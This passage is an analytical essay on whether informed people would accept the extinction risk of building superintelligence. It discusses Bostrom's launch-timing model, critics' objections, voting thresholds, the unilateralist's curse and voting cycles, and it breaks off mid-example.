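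The panel would measure what individuals think once they know more, as a test of informed acceptance requires, but it would not give permission on anyone's behalf. A rejection by the panel would also be a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know what people want, because the members would have heard that person's case first. If 95 members of a random panel accepted building, the share of the whole population that would accept it after the same study would probably be between 89 and 98 percent. That calculation treats the members' answers as independent, but one persuasive member could sway many others. Running several separate panels would show how much this mattered.

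Barnett replied about a week later that several months was too short for most people to become sufficiently informed about such complex questions. He wrote that we trust people with doctorates to design vaccine policy, rather than people who have spent a few months reading about vaccines online. This objection is serious when the experts themselves disagree, because members who heard estimates of 1 and 16 percent would have to decide a dispute that specialists had failed to settle after years of work.

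Greenblatt's proposal could avoid this problem by giving the panel a narrower task. Experts could estimate the odds, and the panel could decide only how much risk it would accept for a given benefit. Expertise in machine learning gives no one special authority to decide whether a cure for Alzheimer's disease is worth a 4 percent chance that everyone dies. If the panel set a limit of 5 percent, its answer would remain useful as the estimates changed.

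Barnett expected a panel to defer largely to expert opinion. He guessed that it would recommend developing AI at roughly the current rate, or slightly slower, with more regulation to protect jobs and children, and that a significant minority would stress staying ahead of China. He doubted that even a recommendation to pause would change his mind much, though he said this would depend on how the exercise was run.

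His main objection was that the panel would answer the wrong question. People think about large policy questions differently from their own lives, and he was more interested in what they want for themselves. For example, a 70-year-old woman on the panel might talk about unemployment, China and the duties of governments, and conclude that humanity should take almost no risk. But if her doctor offered thirty more healthy years at a 10 percent risk of death, she might accept at once. Someone who wants policy to serve people's own interests has good reason to care more about her answer to the doctor. Bostrom's calculation of how much risk people should accept starts from the same kind of personal choice.

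But superintelligence would put other people at risk too, so her answer to the doctor isn't enough either. The organisers could ask each member how much risk they would take with their own life and how much they would let humanity take. If the two figures were close, Barnett's objection would be much weaker. If most members said 10 percent for themselves and 1 percent for humanity, a plan with a 4 percent risk would be within their personal limit but above their limit for humanity.

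## The argument that informed people would accept high risks

The fullest case for accepting a high risk starts from Barnett's question of what people would choose for themselves. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom works out which launch date would give the people now alive the longest and best lives, leaving out everyone who might be born later.

### Where the 97 percent limit comes from

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people would live 40 more years on average, roughly the gap between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more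 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk, people would have 140 expected years, more than three times what they have now. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The very high figure therefore depends on superintelligence ending ageing.

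The general formula uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and weights for the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

A constant death rate of *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so with equal quality weights this is the same calculation as before. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If people could expect only 60 years, it would rise from 33 to 67 percent.

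So far a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom later relaxes this in two ways. He discounts the future, typically at 3 percent a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 and 40 expected years worth about 18. He also lets extra life lose value as people get more of it, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. Applying his formulas to the choice between now and never gives these limits:

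| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 60 years after a successful launch | 33 percent |
| 1,400 years | 97 percent |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3 percent a year | 44 percent |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 72 percent |
| The same, with extra life also losing value | 61 percent |

A modest discount rate alone cuts the famous figure by more than half, though every limit in the table is still high.

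### Why the best date is often soon

For a launch that can wait, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. In his basic model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Beyond that point, another year costs more expected life through ordinary deaths than it gains in safety.

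| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 percent | Best delay if it starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate, and when the starting risk is high. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur during the delay. If it improves very fast, researchers finish most of the work within a year or two.

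Discounting usually favours a later launch, because distant centuries count for less while the risk of dying soon counts almost in full. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier date, because people want that better life soon. If each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, people are more reluctant to risk the years they already have, so the best delay is longer in most cases.

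Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Safety research can speed up once a system exists, because researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their own work instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years until the system is ready. It then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months and by 25 percent over the next year, before progress slows again. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready.

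If developers could also skip the five years of preparation, they would do best to get the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument is sound if having the finished system brings a burst of safety progress, but he assumes the burst and has no measurements of it. The plan also requires developers to stop when competition is fiercest. Bostrom doubts that a leading company would have more than a few months' lead to use for a pause. He also warns that a government ban could drive the work into secret projects or become permanent.

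### What a year of waiting costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of eight billion. Bostrom's basic model assumes that 2.5 percent die each year, or 200 million. It uses a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, whereas in reality most people are fairly safe for decades and then die in old age. For short delays, the model therefore overstates the deaths from waiting by a factor of about three.

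Suppose a year's work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent. Waiting would then prevent 160 million expected deaths, which is 2 percent of eight billion. Meanwhile 62 million people would die of other causes. An immediate launch would have had an 80 percent chance of saving them, so waiting would lose about 50 million expected lives, fewer than it would save. With the model's figure of 200 million deaths from other causes, waiting would lose 160 million expected lives, as many as it would save, which explains why the best delay in the table is only eight months.

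At the real death rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent instead of 19. A fall from 20 percent to that level would take about eleven years, though the best delay would be somewhat shorter because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The death rate matters less for the short pause after the system is ready. When Bostrom cuts it almost to zero during that pause, the best pause in the scenario above grows only from nine months to 1.3 years, because safety progress slows down.

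He advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. His general point, that more people die the longer we wait, is correct.

### From interests to acceptance

All of these results concern people's interests. A launch at a 30 percent risk might lengthen the average life, and informed people might still find a 30 percent risk intolerable. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from what serves them, for example because they love a grandchild or care about future generations. To predict acceptance from his model, one would have to add that informed people:

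- care mainly about the length and quality of their own lives;
- would stake the years they have on a higher average;
- believe in something like the 1,400 years, and expect to get them;
- do not give great weight to their children, strangers, future generations or the survival of humanity.

It is hard to assume that people would believe the 1,400-year figure. When a commenter on the forum version of the paper called it arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high risk. Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, the average gain would be about four and a half hours. If one person in ten got it, average remaining life expectancy would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would still be 77 percent, but someone who expected not to get it would have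 no reason to accept any risk.

Another objection was that the model includes no outcome worse than death. Superintelligence might let a few people rule everyone else forever, and anyone who took this possibility seriously would accept less risk.

Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value staying alive. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study also suggests that the promise of a better life might not persuade old people to risk the life they have, although giving up a month for certain is different from risking death for a chance at centuries more.

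Bostrom expects people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry for the sake of their grandparents. But this covers only people who are already alive. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who commented on the forum version, pointed out that ordinary people also want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that they do. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, and said that he had left the question of humanity's survival for possible later work.

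Even a little concern for future generations greatly delays the launch. One commenter rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Even with this sacrifice, people would expect to live about 1,000 years.

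Another commenter thought that most people care too little about the distant future for this to matter. He cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is evidence that not everyone puts humanity's survival first. But a person can think extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves and still refuse a 30 percent chance of eight billion deaths.

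Models that do count future generations tend to give much lower figures for acceptable risk. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors should accept more risk.

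### What the model was meant to show

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept risks close to Bostrom's limits. He thinks that if people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism and won't accept it when it means a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which he thinks should come from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

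The complaint about consent is fair. The prediction is only a guess about people's first reaction, and Greenblatt's panel could show whether months of study would change that reaction.

A commenter objected to the 97 percent figure by comparing it to killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years. The commenter argued that almost everybody would find this monstrous, even though it gives the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone and at least leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is "acceptable". He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the commenter's deal would treat people very unequally.

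His answer is right about the mathematics, but the paper's wording encourages the misreading. The 97 percent figure is in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and according to the abstract, high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting". Elsewhere Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. In the comments, he declined to defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, and described it as one part of a more complex view. Häggström calls such disclaimers a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

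Kulveit also objected that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say, as if a planner were choosing the date of the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably decides, and that an analysis of the odds can inform the decision. On this reading, the paper is part of the evidence that Tomas or a citizens' panel would study, and it can't replace their answer.

### A limit of 2 percent

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson's own is 2 percent, according to Häggström. Much like Bostrom, he reasons that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from them. But his limit is far below the 33 percent or more that Bostrom's simple model gives for a choice between launching now and never launching. Aaronson is very well informed, so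 his answer is a small piece of evidence that informed people would not necessarily accept risks that high.

Even a two percent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, a number that Häggström notes may shock some people. He declines to name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

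Häggström also warns against applying such a limit separately to every release. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for those of every rival company. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which would first fall below 50 percent after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06 percent.

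The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on whether today's safety methods work at all, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the methods work, and the total risk grows more slowly. But a later system may be far more capable than the ones that proved harmless, and then their record would be little evidence that it is safe. Anyone who asks the public to accept a risk should therefore state whether the figure covers one system or the whole course of development.

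### The young, the old and the ill

Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to benefit from an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Consider a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left, an 80-year-old with eight years left, and a patient with one. Their chances of dying in the coming year are about 0.07, 6 and 63 percent. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and all three care only about how long they live, the basic model gives them these limits:

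| | Now or never, with 1,400 years after a launch | Now or never, with 20 extra years | Risk at which to stop waiting, with 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 96 percent | 25 percent | Close to zero |
| 80-year-old | 99 percent | 71 percent | 37 percent |
| Seriously ill patient | 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent |

The 20-year-old's answers differ most. If her only alternative were never to launch, she should accept a 96 percent risk for a chance at 1,400 years of life. But if she can wait, she should do so for as long as AI safety is improving and her own risk of death stays low, because her yearly risk is already about what it would be after a successful launch. A panel that offered her only "now" or "never" would record her as willing to accept almost any risk.

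Some ethical views give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom points out that this would usually favor an earlier launch, since the old and the ill have less to lose and less time to wait. It would favor a later one if, as some might think, a person who reaches seventy has already had a full life, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people tire of old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

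Whatever the weights, the same launch applies to all three people. At a 37 percent risk of death, the 80-year-old would be ready to launch, the patient would have wanted to launch long before, and the 20-year-old would face a risk she could have avoided by waiting.

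## How many people must agree

A doctor can treat patients who consent and leave others alone, but launching superintelligence at a time that suits a dying patient also endangers a 20-year-old who would rather wait.

Häggström uses a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to show why medical consent doesn't carry over to projects that affect many people. Giving every affected person a veto would in effect ban such projects, and the technological progress that made the world rich would stop. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they never agreed to. Hansson thinks nobody should call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

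A strict right not to be put at risk would be just as restrictive as a veto. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, so a right against every such risk would make human society impossible. The right could apply only above some probability, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for setting that threshold. The thresholds usually proposed for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. He warns that these figures describe what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable.

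Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". To get it, countries would have to hold elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. That leaves open what share of voters would have to agree.

He considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest analogy to superintelligence, because it too could affect virtually everyone. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* compares three ways of getting consent to it. Explicit consent means asking each person, but nobody can ask everyone on Earth, let alone people not yet born, and those who refuse can't move to an unaltered climate. Implied consent means inferring agreement from similar risks that people already accept. This requires an objective measure of risk, assumes that people apply the same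 values in every setting, and lets experts decide for everyone else. Hypothetical consent relies on what people would agree to, so nobody has to be asked, but it faces Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract.

Wong argues that people who insist on explicit consent rely on an ideal of democracy in which a decision is legitimate only if the people it affects take part in it. Someone who prefers representative democracy may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide on people's behalf. Representation works better within one country than for superintelligence. A voter in Kenya can't remove the American officials who regulate OpenAI, so even a fair American vote would not represent her.

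### One hundred people and their limits

Suppose 100 people have studied the evidence, and each names the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept from building superintelligence. Forty accept up to 50 percent, 35 accept up to 5 percent, and 20 accept up to 0.1 percent. The other five would refuse however small the risk.

Anyone who accepts a large risk also accepts a smaller one. So 95 people accept a risk of 0.1 percent, 75 accept a risk of 5 percent, and 40 accept a risk of 50 percent.

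| Share that must accept | Highest risk the rule permits |
|---|---|
| Any one person | 50 percent |
| Simple majority | 5 percent |
| Two-thirds | 5 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 95 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Everyone | None |

The effect of requiring more people to agree depends on where the gaps between people's risk limits happen to be. Here, moving from a simple majority to two-thirds makes no difference, but moving from 75 to 76 percent cuts the permitted risk by a factor of 50, and moving from 95 to 96 percent rules out building altogether.

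In a world of eight billion people, a 5 percent risk of killing everyone amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent risk to 8 million. Even a 0.1 percent risk is 100 times the higher of the two usual limits that Hansson reports, though those limits apply to hazards with much smaller benefits.

### What a higher threshold costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which later votes will go their way. That person expects two kinds of cost.

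External costs are the harm a person suffers from other people's decisions. These costs are highest when any single member can commit the whole group, and they fall as more members have to agree. They are zero when everyone must agree, because nobody would knowingly agree to be harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise as more members have to agree, very steeply near unanimity.

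The best rule for this person minimizes the sum of the two costs. Suppose, for illustration, that they expect external costs of 40 under a simple majority, 10 under a 90 percent rule and none under unanimity, and decision costs of 5, 15 and 200. The totals are 45, 25 and 200, so the 90 percent rule is best. A person can therefore want strong protection and still reject a veto for everyone.

Decision costs rise steeply because some people withhold their agreement to get a better deal. Under a low threshold, the others can turn to someone else if one person asks for too much. Under unanimity, each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent, and can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expect the largest rewards to go to whoever seems most stubborn and unreasonable. They also include the value of agreements that never happen in decision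 costs, so any cures lost because negotiations failed under a high threshold would count too.

The 90 and 95 percent rules permit the same risk in the example, but they give holdouts different amounts of power. If the risk is 0.1 percent, 95 people find it acceptable. Under a 90 percent rule, the project needs only 90 of them, so none of them can block it alone. Under a 95 percent rule, it needs all 95, so any of them could demand a favour in return for agreeing. One voter among billions could not bargain like this in a secret ballot, but a government could in treaty negotiations.

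Buchanan and Tullock recommend something close to unanimity where a collective decision could do a person severe damage, such as taking away their property. Their example is a zoning board that needs the agreement of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. They see nothing special about a simple majority, and write that 51 percent seems little better than 49. Superintelligence could do much more damage than a zoning change, so their argument supports a high threshold for building it, though it doesn't give a number.

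Buchanan and Tullock's argument works best when people don't know which side they will be on. A dying patient knows that she wants a low threshold and a cautious 20-year-old knows that she wants a high one, so they will disagree about the voting rule just as they disagree about the risk. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into predictable, lasting coalitions, one of which is dominant.

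### Paying the people who object

If a project does more good than harm, the people who gain from it could pay the people who lose enough that everyone agrees. In the book's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. The neighbours could pay a tax to fund a device that removes the smoke, and both they and the factory's owners could be content. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would always want unanimity if bargaining took no time or effort, and that only the time and effort of reaching decisions justifies requiring less.

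Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 3 percent, which 75 of the 100 people accept. Some of the 20 more cautious people might agree in return for money or a guaranteed share of the benefits. The five who refuse any risk might turn down any offer, in which case compensation could bring the total to at most 95.

Nobody would be left to give or receive compensation after a catastrophe, so Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose compensating people for the risk itself. They describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the danger. They argue that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

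That is a good reason to share the benefits, but it isn't her consent. She might receive a generous share and still wish nobody had taken the risk. A promise to pay after a successful launch is also worth less than payment beforehand, because after the launch the developer may no longer need anyone's agreement.

Payments can also make people's answers less honest. If developers offer $10,000 to each of the 20 cautious people, the bill is $200,000. But the other 75 then have a reason to claim that they are cautious too. If they all did, the bill would rise to $950,000 and their answers would hide how much risk they accept. Paying everyone $10,000 would cost $1 million, but nobody could get more by pretending to be cautious.

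### The case for a simple majority

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1969) compared voting rules by how often a typical member gets their way. A member loses when the group rejects a motion they support or adopts one they oppose. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that a simple majority minimizes the combined probability of these two outcomes, assuming that members don't know their future preferences and vote independently.

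Suppose each member of a committee of five is equally likely to support or oppose a motion. If three votes are enough to pass it, a member gets their way about 69 percent of the time. If four votes are needed, the figure falls to 62.5 percent. Under unanimity it is only about 53 percent, because a member who opposes a motion can always stop it but a member who supports one rarely sees it pass. If any single member can pass a motion, the figure is also about 53 percent, for the opposite reason.

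The result depends on treating both disappointments as equally bad. Rae said he was setting aside how strongly people hold their preferences, and he noted that a conservative might mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. Someone who wants superintelligence and doesn't get it this year can try again next year if they are still alive, but someone who voted against it and dies in the resulting catastrophe can't.

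The other assumptions also fit poorly. Many people already know which side they are on, and their votes aren't independent, since they share newspapers, governments and circumstances. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that majority rule is often the best of the rules that treat voters equally and give them no reason to vote dishonestly. But when people's preferences are correlated, another rule can sometimes be better for everyone. Rae's measure also makes most sense over a long series of votes, in which the losers of one vote may win a later one, whereas the decision to build superintelligence may be final. With three options, such as building now, later or never, one majority can prefer now to later, another later to never, and another never to now.

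Counting the two disappointments differently gives a different threshold. Suppose that building against a person's will is *w* times as bad as not building against a person's will, and that a share *s* of the population wants to build. Building then does *w*(1 − *s*) of harm and not building does *s*, so building does less harm when

*s* > *w*/(*w* + 1).

The threshold is 50 percent if *w* is 1, as in Rae's result, 67 percent if *w* is 2, 90 percent if *w* is 9, and 95 percent if *w* is 19. No finite value of *w* requires unanimity. The same formula gives how confident a decision-maker should be in an estimate of humanity's verdict. Here, however, *s* is a share of people, and getting 95 percent of people to agree is much harder than reaching 95 percent confidence that most people agree.

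### What happens if too few people agree

Suppose nobody may build superintelligence until 95 percent of people accept it. Six objectors out of 100 can then prevent it. If companies may build unless 95 percent of people object, six supporters out of 100 can keep the companies going. With the same 100 people as before, the two defaults give these results:

| Risk of catastrophe | Who accepts it | No building unless 95 accept | Simple majority | Building continues unless 95 object |
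|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 95 | Build | Build | Build |
| 3 percent | 75 | Do not build | Build | Build |
| 10 percent | 40 | Do not build | Do not build | Build |
| 60 percent | 0 | Do not build | Do not build | Do not build |

A threshold of 95 percent can therefore permit risks of up to 0.1 percent or up to 50 percent, depending on the default. Under a simple majority, the default matters only if the vote is tied. The higher the threshold, the more often the default determines the result.

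*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) accepts that people may want to protect the status quo by requiring overwhelming support to amend a constitution. In the dispute over superintelligence, both sides can claim to be defending the status quo, opponents because no superintelligence exists and companies because they are free to try to build one.

People make constitutions hard to change partly because a bad change can do lasting damage. That reason favours "no building" as the default, since launching a superintelligence would change the world much more than restricting a few companies would. CEV is similarly cautious because it makes "no" easier to reach than "yes". But a ban also leads to deaths, and one that only 95 percent of humanity could lift might remain for decades after it stopped being justified. The Future of Life Institute does not define "strong public buy-in", its own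 standard for lifting a ban.

Buchanan and Tullock compare every collective rule with leaving an activity in private hands. Someone who fears that a majority will take their land may put up with a neighbour's smoke rather than let a majority regulate it. The comparison is different for superintelligence, because private companies could already do the worst damage. Requiring near-unanimity before a government may restrain them would protect the companies' freedom to endanger everyone else's lives.

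*Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (Liberty Matters, 2015) distinguishes two meanings of unanimity. It can mean that any group whose members all agree may go ahead, or that the whole political community must authorise an action. The group version suits a chess club, whose games endanger nobody. But an AI company could meet it with the agreement of only its founders, staff and investors, even though billions of outsiders would share the risk.

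Governments would also need enough support to establish the "no building" default. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose their voting rules unanimously, and set aside the question of who decides that this choice must be unanimous. If a ban on superintelligence needed everyone's agreement, one refusal would leave companies free to build, as they are now. Anyone who insists on unanimity at every stage therefore accepts the present default.

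### Letting any willing developer decide

Without a ban, one willing developer with enough money and skill can decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many harmful projects even if every developer wants only the common good. Each developer estimates a project's value with some error, so the one with the most optimistic estimate may launch a project that is harmful.

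If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the project good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one launches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the developers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance of a harmful launch is 16 percent with one developer, 58 percent with five, and 82 percent with ten.

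In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Each developer could reduce the problem by asking what its estimate would mean if all the others thought the project was bad. In one version of the model, where the average project has a value of zero, each of four developers should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value to be at least 1. Developers could also share their evidence or hold a vote. If five developers followed a majority vote in the example above, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 58 percent to about 3 percent.

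But a vote among developers alone would be biased. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. For example, researchers who thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build may never have founded an AI company, so they would have no vote.

The model may overstate the danger if developers make similar mistakes, because each additional company then adds less risk. It may also understate the danger, because it leaves out real companies' desire for profit and prestige.

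Acting alone has sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They add that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the unilateralist's curse, but that this pressure is probably weaker in science today.

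Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often prevent the harm. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. If a company launches a superintelligence by mistake, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

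The same mathematics counts against giving everyone a veto. If the project's true value is +1 and any of five people can block it, there is again a 58 percent chance that somebody blocks it by mistake. Even if its value were +3, the chance would be about 74 percent with a thousand people holding vetoes.

### What could justify 95 percent

One reason to choose 95 percent over unanimity is that people make mistakes when they answer. Suppose all 100 people would accept a plan, but each has a 2 percent chance of misreading the question and saying no. The plan would get all 100 votes only 13 percent of the time, but it would get at least 95 of them about 98 percent of the time. This is a reason to allow some error, but not a reason to pick 95 percent in particular, since 97 percent would work just as well in a large population.

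Another reason is that some objections may be unreasonable. The five people who reject every risk are like Karl, who refused even a one-in-a-billion risk. But a percentage is at best a rough substitute for examining the objections, because good and bad ones count equally. Under a 95 percent rule, six people in a hundred could block approval for Karl's reason, while four with excellent reasons could not.

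The harm to objectors could also justify the figure, if building AI over one person's objection is 19 times as bad as not building it when another person wants it. That ratio is hard to justify by life expectancy alone. A 3 percent risk of death shortens the expected life of a healthy person with 60 years left by 1.8 years, while not building might deprive a dying patient of a chance at decades more life. Supporters of a high threshold must therefore also claim that endangering people who refuse is morally much worse than failing to rescue people who ask for help. Many people believe this about surgeons, who may not endanger one patient to save another, but we can't infer from that belief whether the ratio is 5, 19 or 100.

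If the harm to an objector grows with the risk, a single threshold for all risks is also hard to defend. Suppose *w* is proportional to the risk and equals 9 when the risk is 1 percent. The threshold is then 47 percent for a 0.1 percent risk, 90 percent for a 1 percent risk, and about 98 percent for a 5 percent risk. Among the 100 people, this sliding rule would permit risks of up to about 0.3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under a 95 percent rule and 5 percent under majority rule.

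Rousseau, in a passage that Rae quotes, held that urgent decisions should need smaller majorities and that graver ones should need closer to unanimity. Building superintelligence is grave for everyone and urgent for people who are dying, so his advice supports requiring both a larger majority and a smaller one.

In the example, 95 percent is also the highest whole-number threshold that permits building advanced AI. If one more person refused every risk, a 95 percent threshold would prevent it too. Someone who already knew the 100 answers could choose 95 percent to allow a 0.1 percent risk, or 96 percent to prevent building, and present either as a demand for near-universal approval. People would therefore have to agree on the threshold before anyone counted the answers.

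## Combining the preferences of a population

If people settle on a threshold in advance and every voter is fully informed, somebody still has to combine their answers into one decision. Economists and philosophers have found several ways this can go wrong even when no voter has made a mistake.

### A majority against every option

Three groups of equal size have studied the evidence on superintelligence and ranked the options of building it now, later and never:

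| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The impatient | Now | Later | Never |
| The cautious | Later | Never | Now |
| The reluctant | Never | Now | Later |

The impatient want cures as soon as possible. The cautious want superintelligence once it is safe, but would rather never have it than launch it today. The reluctant would prefer a world without it, but they think if somebody is going to build it, a delay would give a less careful government time to build it first.

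Each ranking makes sense. But two-thirds of the people prefer now to later, two-thirds prefer later to never, and two-thirds prefer never to now. Whichever option they adopt, two-thirds would rather switch to another. Economists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* begins with an example in a group of three people.

More information might not resolve the cycle, because the groups could already agree on all the facts. A threshold above two-thirds would prevent the cycle, but only because no option could then defeat another, leaving the default in place.

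### Who gains from the wording of the question

Someone who knows these rankings can get any result they like by choosing what people vote on first. Suppose the winner of the first vote faces the remaining option in a second vote:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or later | Now | Now or never | Never |
| Later or never | Later | Later or now | Now |
| Never or now | Never | Never or later | Later |

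The option left out of the first vote always wins the second. A company that wanted to build superintelligence now could therefore guarantee that result by proposing a first vote between "later" and "never". The proposal would sound sensible, because humanity would start by deciding whether it ever wants superintelligence.

A company could ask people whether to build advanced AI now or later, a regulator who wanted a delay could ask about later or never, and a campaigner for a permanent ban could ask about now or never. Each could honestly report that two-thirds of the public agreed with them.

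Splitting an option in two can also change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. Similarly, if 52 percent of voters wanted a pause in AI development and 48 percent wanted to build now, building now could win on a ballot that offered both a five-year and a ten-year pause.

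The method of counting matters too. In another of their examples, relabelled here with the three build options, 23 people vote as follows:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Now | Later | Never |
| 4 | Now | Never | Later |
| 9 | Later | Never | Now |
| 4 | Never | Now | Later |
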